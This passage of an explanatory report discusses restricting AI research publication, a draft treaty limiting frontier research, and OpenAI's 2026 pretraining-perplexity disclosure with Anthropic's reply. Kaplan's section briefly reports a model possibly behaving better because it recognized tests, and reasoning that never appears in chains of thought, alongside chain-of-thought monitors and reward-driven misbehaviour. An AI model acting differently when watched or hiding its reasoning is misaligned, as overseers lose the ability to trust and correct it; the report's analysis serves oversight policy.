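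Every project is secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private one with certain groups, such as another safety organization. A coordinator, initially Leahy, has access to everything. Staff may publish something from a private project only if everyone on the project and a strong majority of the trusted outsiders they consult agree. Anyone who deliberately leaks information, including a senior manager, loses their job.

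Conjecture used a calculation to explain why it needed written lists. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.95^30, or 21%. At 99% each, the chance is still only 74%. The company therefore wanted few people to know each secret, even within its own staff.

Its examples of hazardous information include code and techniques for training networks faster, as well as the fact that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a technique others have already published. Revealing this fact would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, which a rule protecting only new discoveries would not cover.

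Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy makes research less effective, because people get better ideas by discussing their work widely. It also expected secrecy to strain employees emotionally. Many of them were young immigrants who socialized mainly with colleagues, and people who can't talk about their work may feel isolated. Isolated employees are more likely to leak, so the company considered letting a trusted friend know roughly what a secret project involved.

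Conjecture's policy describes procedures in detail but gives little guidance on deciding whether a new idea is dangerous, leaving most of that judgment to project leaders and the coordinator. The company planned to review the policy every quarter. Outsiders can hardly tell how well it worked, because they don't know whether the company made any dangerous discoveries and kept them secret.

MIRI and Conjecture could control only what their own staff published. Neither trained frontier models, and larger AI developers were free to search for the same methods. Unless MIRI or Conjecture had found something that those developers would have taken a long time to find themselves, keeping their research private cannot have had much effect on the frontier.

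### Why export controls don't cover published research

A government could bind more people than a company policy can, but American export law deliberately exempts published research. The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical information abroad. Section 734.7 excludes unclassified information that has been "made available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination".

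A company can meet this condition by publishing in a journal that anyone can buy, placing a document in a public library, presenting at an open conference or posting on a public website. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that a researcher submits to a journal for publication. Narrow exceptions apply to some encryption software and to computer files that can be used to make gun parts.

Export controls can't stop a company from publishing a training method, because they exclude published information. If the government added training recipes for frontier models to its list of controlled technology, a company would need a licence to email its recipe to an engineer in Beijing, but not to post it on its website, where anyone there could read it. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary science, since requiring a licence for every paper would be unworkable and information that is already public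 can't be recalled.

The US government came closest to controlling AI models themselves in January 2025, when it issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights were public. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule.

### A draft treaty that restricts research

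MIRI's Technical Governance Team has proposed going much further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty to delay AI that far exceeds human abilities until it is safe to build. A coalition of countries would limit how much computation developers use for training. It would also restrict research that contributes to frontier AI or that could help developers evade the treaty's inspections, such as work on hiding training runs.

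A limit on computation becomes weaker as methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. If that rate continues, a developer at the limit could after four years train a model that would have needed 64 times as much computation at the start. The gain might be much smaller, because Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress in methods depended on larger scale, which the treaty would prevent.

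*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) distinguishes banned research from controlled research, which inspectors would monitor. It lists the main targets as research on frontier AI and general-purpose capabilities, and possibly AI chip design. The proposed treaty is meant to be as narrow as possible, so a laboratory could still build, for example, a system that only designs drugs.

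Inspectors would focus on people and organizations that are relatively likely to do banned research because they have the right skills and resources or do similar work legally. The draft treaty favours non-invasive checks. It uses a list of approved methods, so that a novel algorithm in an AI system would be evidence of banned research. These checks would not stop a country that broke the treaty openly. The coalition would respond to that first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Governments could introduce the restrictions in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

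In the United States, a ban on publishing would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, even though its writer had relied largely on public sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. Governments can more easily require secrecy as a condition of a job, a contract or research funding, but that would not cover an independent researcher who never agreed to it.

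Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chips, because a person can think of a better algorithm without leaving evidence for an inspector, and can often test it on a small scale, as the H3 team did. But limits on computation would also help restrain research, because small experiments can favour the wrong method, as Khatri and colleagues found.

It would also be hard to separate banned research from permitted research. Inspectors in 2022 would probably have classed Anthropic's work on induction heads as safety research, yet it contributed to H3, a language model architecture. A country outside the treaty might even use a public list of banned topics to decide what to research.

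Independent discovery is a stronger objection to keeping results secret than to banning research. Suppose 20 groups are looking for a method, and each has a 5% chance of finding it in any year. On average, one of them will find it in about a year. If that group keeps quiet, the other 19 will go on looking, and another will probably find it about a year later. If a treaty leaves only two groups looking, the average wait for the first discovery is about ten years. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the groups work independently and are equally capable. Still, the example shows why the draft treaty restricts research as well as papers, and why the treaty would need to cover most of the capable groups.

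### When restriction can work

Whether a publication restriction holds depends on how many people must cooperate and on whether they rely on something a few people control. In early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial experiment, yet one refusal ended the agreement. Breit's plan had to cover many more physicists, but nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office. AI researchers can post their work online without an editor's approval. The closest equivalent to that editor is the few companies with enough chips for frontier experiments, which already decide what their employees may publish.

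Money affects who is willing to withhold research. Joliot's team feared losing funds if others published first, whereas MIRI needed only a few donors to accept secrecy. Szilard proposed paying young physicists extra if they gave up a publication, because they still had to make their names. Leading AI companies already pay their researchers very well and gain from secrecy. Universities and start-ups that use papers to attract staff would need compensation, such as the later publication and credit that Breit promised.

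Restrictions on publication work for longer when a result is expensive to rediscover. Students reproduced GPT-2 within months, and Moonshot AI announced a reasoning model like DeepSeek's on the same day DeepSeek announced its own. A result that takes thousands of chips to find would be easier to protect, unless someone who knows it changes employers. In the case of graphite, the shortage of material mattered more than the lack of information, and the same may be true of advanced chips in AI.

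Agreement between rivals matters most when each can learn from what the other publishes. Szilard argued in 1939 that if the Americans stopped publishing, Joliot would eventually have to stop too, because otherwise they would see his results without sharing their own. Columbia's physicists gave up the plan before anyone could test this. By 1940 the United States could act without Germany's agreement, since German physicists had already stopped publishing. In AI, an American restriction alone would not stop Chinese developers from publishing.

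## OpenAI's disclosure of its pretraining measurements in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with a graph of how well the company's pretrained models had predicted text since GPT-3.5. Hindustan Times noted that AI companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki published them because he wanted developers to use them to agree on limits. His reason was much the same as Szilard's for asking physicists to withhold their measurements, which was to slow a dangerous technology.

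### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss in the scaling-law papers, the average of −ln p over many tokens.

Suppose a model predicts a four-token line of code, giving the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The errors are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.83. The perplexity is e^0.83, or 2.3, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens each time. If a better model gives the last token a probability of 0.2, the log-perplexity falls to 0.66 and the perplexity to 1.9.

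OpenAI's main test set is a sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki didn't report scores for GPT-2 and GPT-3, because how well those models predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. The table gives his figures, plus the score that 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports for an unreleased model in the graph. The third column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, e^(−loss).

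| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive chains of thought |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.73 | 48% | – |
| Expected next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

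These small differences add up over a long text. Over a 20-token passage, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token makes the model about 20 times as likely to produce exactly the right text.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between scores of 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

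### What OpenAI kept back

The post doesn't give the size of any model, the computation or data used to train it, or the changes that lowered its loss. Other developers can't score their own models on OpenAI's code without the company's permission. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation, although AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

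Some measurements come close to being methods because they indicate how to get a result as well as how good it is. Developers could act on the 2020 scaling laws, for example, because the laws related loss to a model's size, data and computation. OpenAI's 2026 graph relates loss only to dates, so a reader can see that the models improved but can't tell whether OpenAI used ten times the computation or a better algorithm.

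Pachocki acknowledged that the graph "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Competitors also learned that a loss of 0.73 is reachable and that OpenAI expects to go lower.

The graph may have been more useful to other developers for showing which stage of training had improved. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Most of OpenAI's progress in those three years must therefore have come from later stages, such as the reinforcement learning behind its reasoning models. Anyone could test GPT-6 Astra and see that it was better, but they couldn't tell from its answers that pretraining was improving again. After seeing the graph, a developer that had moved most of its researchers to reinforcement learning might want to move some back to pretraining.

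The day before, OpenAI had published other internal measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In its breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A rival can learn from the breakdown, but not from the overall rate, where agents are already worth using.

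Anthropic seems to have made a similar distinction when the non-profit METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A rival that knew what was holding Anthropic back could work on the same problem first.

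### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki thinks AI could lead to a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as OpenAI's models recently solved one open problem after another in mathematics. He expects AI to help with safety too, but not fast enough to keep up with those advances.

He wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone, and would then set further limits. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared rules for testing such models and challenging the case for their safety before anyone uses them, even inside the company.

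Perplexity has some advantages for this purpose. A developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and models are unlikely to reach a perfect score, though they often do on ordinary tests. It also works the same way whether people or AI systems did the research.

Pachocki did not propose a number or a date for the first limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the plan doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

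He lists four weaknesses of perplexity himself:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so it is hard to compare their scores.
- Predicting text isn't a task that people care about in itself.
- Perplexity misses advances made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

Choosing a limit is hard because the floor is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% if it is 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

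机器之心 reports that a METR analysis on 24 November found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since the start of 2026, but that growth in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up nearly as much. A limit that seemed to allow a year of progress could therefore allow much more or much less.

### Replies from METR, Microsoft and independent critics

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure in a reply quoted by thezvi and called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was less sure that perplexity was the right measure but thought using it was much better than limiting computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using computation more efficiently.

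In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, published a few days earlier, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed a way to limit the computation companies spend on making models more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies avoid the limit by relabeling their work. Tenobrus's objection also applies to this plan.

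Within a day, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that the company's pretrained model MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the test set and the two models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which measures error relative to the length of the text instead of the number of tokens.

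Suppose one model splits a file into 300 tokens with an average loss per token (log-perplexity) of 0.80, and another splits it into 240 longer tokens with an average of 1.00. The total loss is 240 for both, so they predict the file equally well, but the first model's log-perplexity is 20% lower.

GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether OpenAI's graph corrects for this. If it doesn't, it may understate the progress in 2024 and so make the later improvement look more sudden. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worried more generally that the graph's shape was an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubted this, though he noted that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Anthropic's figures, published in December, are evidence against Ord's suggestion because they come from a different company's data and also fall faster in 2026.

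PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers who warn that a low loss doesn't prove that a model is accurate. For example, a model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and a wrong token 0.55 on each of two predictions has an average loss of 0.80 but gets both wrong. A model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 has a higher average loss, 0.86, but gets one right.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, considered a simple version of the limit, under which nobody would train a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judged that this would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing. They worried that companies could game it, and pointed out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z and the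 model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. This adds about 0.10 to its loss, which would put a model that otherwise scores 0.70 above a limit of 0.75.

### Anthropic publishes its own curve

Some critics wanted Anthropic to publish its figures too. Nathan Calvin suspected that the unredacted METR report already contained them, and argued that OpenAI's disclosure showed such figures couldn't be very commercially sensitive. thezvi thought securities law might prevent Anthropic from publishing before 14 December because of its recent IPO.

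Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was "responding in kind" and released the company's pretraining losses since the first Claude.

Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and three versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 between June 2024 and February 2025, 机器之心 reports. By April 2026 Anthropic had reached 0.250 with Mythos Preview. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, reached 0.237, and an internal model from November reached 0.225. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). The figures therefore don't show whether Claude predicts text better than OpenAI's models.

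Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor sole basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in the table come from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
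| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

He also expects companies to distort the measure. A developer can make its loss look worse by changing how it ends pretraining or what it trains the model to predict, without weakening the finished product. This would barely affect sales, because customers don't pay for a low loss, whereas a company that made its finished models score badly on capability tests would lose business.

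His third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, models built on stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing tests, so it may have behaved better because it noticed it was being tested. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretraining also lets models do more reasoning that never appears in their chains of thought, which is one of OpenAI's main reasons for wanting a limit.

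He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and companies would wait before using a new model to build its successor.

In early December, people were still calling on Google to publish its figures.

### Could the measurements speed up the race?

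Anthropic probably learned little from OpenAI's curve about how to make better models. Its own loss had already fallen well before November, so it didn't need OpenAI to show that work on pretraining still produced gains. A follower could learn more. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, and says one advantage of being behind is that they can use efficiency gains American companies have already proved. OpenAI's graph shows that pretraining could still be improved, but followers still have to work out how.

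Some of the replies may have helped rivals more than the original post did. In October, Microsoft had disclosed that a model called MAI-Base-2, apparently the one Suleyman later scored, had 2.8 trillion parameters and used 80 billion of them for each token. Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days, or about 14.6 million processor-hours, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). A competitor that knows both the score and the processor-hours can estimate how much computing power it would need to match a recent OpenAI base model, which it can't do from OpenAI's graph.

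Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many of them far fewer. 机器之心 notes that laws in California and New York use that number to define frontier models, so legislators had good reason to want this information. But a developer behind the frontier with enough chips for a run of that size also learns that better methods could bring it to the frontier. Kaplan cautioned that developers still need a great deal of computation for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

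Kaplan's capability scores might put more pressure on OpenAI than any loss figure, because the companies can't compare their losses directly. Anthropic's November internal model scored 186.3, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, and it had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. Even so, OpenAI now knows roughly how good Anthropic's private model is. It could respond by hurrying, like developer A in the invented example of 2030, or it might be relieved if it had feared that Anthropic was further ahead.

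Publication could still slow the frontier overall. If the figures helped someone reach a given capability two weeks sooner, but also made possible a limit that delayed everyone by three months, the net delay would be about eleven weeks. No such limit existed by early December. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, but he had already called for pacing in September, so OpenAI's disclosure can't have contributed much to that decision.

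Any acceleration would also take time to appear. Microsoft's pretraining run alone took more than five weeks, and a company that changed its plans in November would need to run experiments before pretraining and train the model further afterwards. Its next model would probably not be ready before spring 2027. By then competitors would also have reacted to Astra itself, so a general rise in pretraining spending would be weak evidence that the disclosure had an effect.

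Dated internal records would be better evidence, especially if they cite OpenAI's graph in a decision after 22 November to move staff or chips to pretraining. Embedded evaluators could look for such decisions if companies let them see planning documents. They could also check whether any developer had postponed or cancelled a run because of an agreed limit. Outsiders could compare Microsoft with developers that had no access to OpenAI's test set. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032, so it probably learned little from the graph. If other developers' pretraining losses began to fall faster and Microsoft's did not, the disclosure would be a plausible cause.
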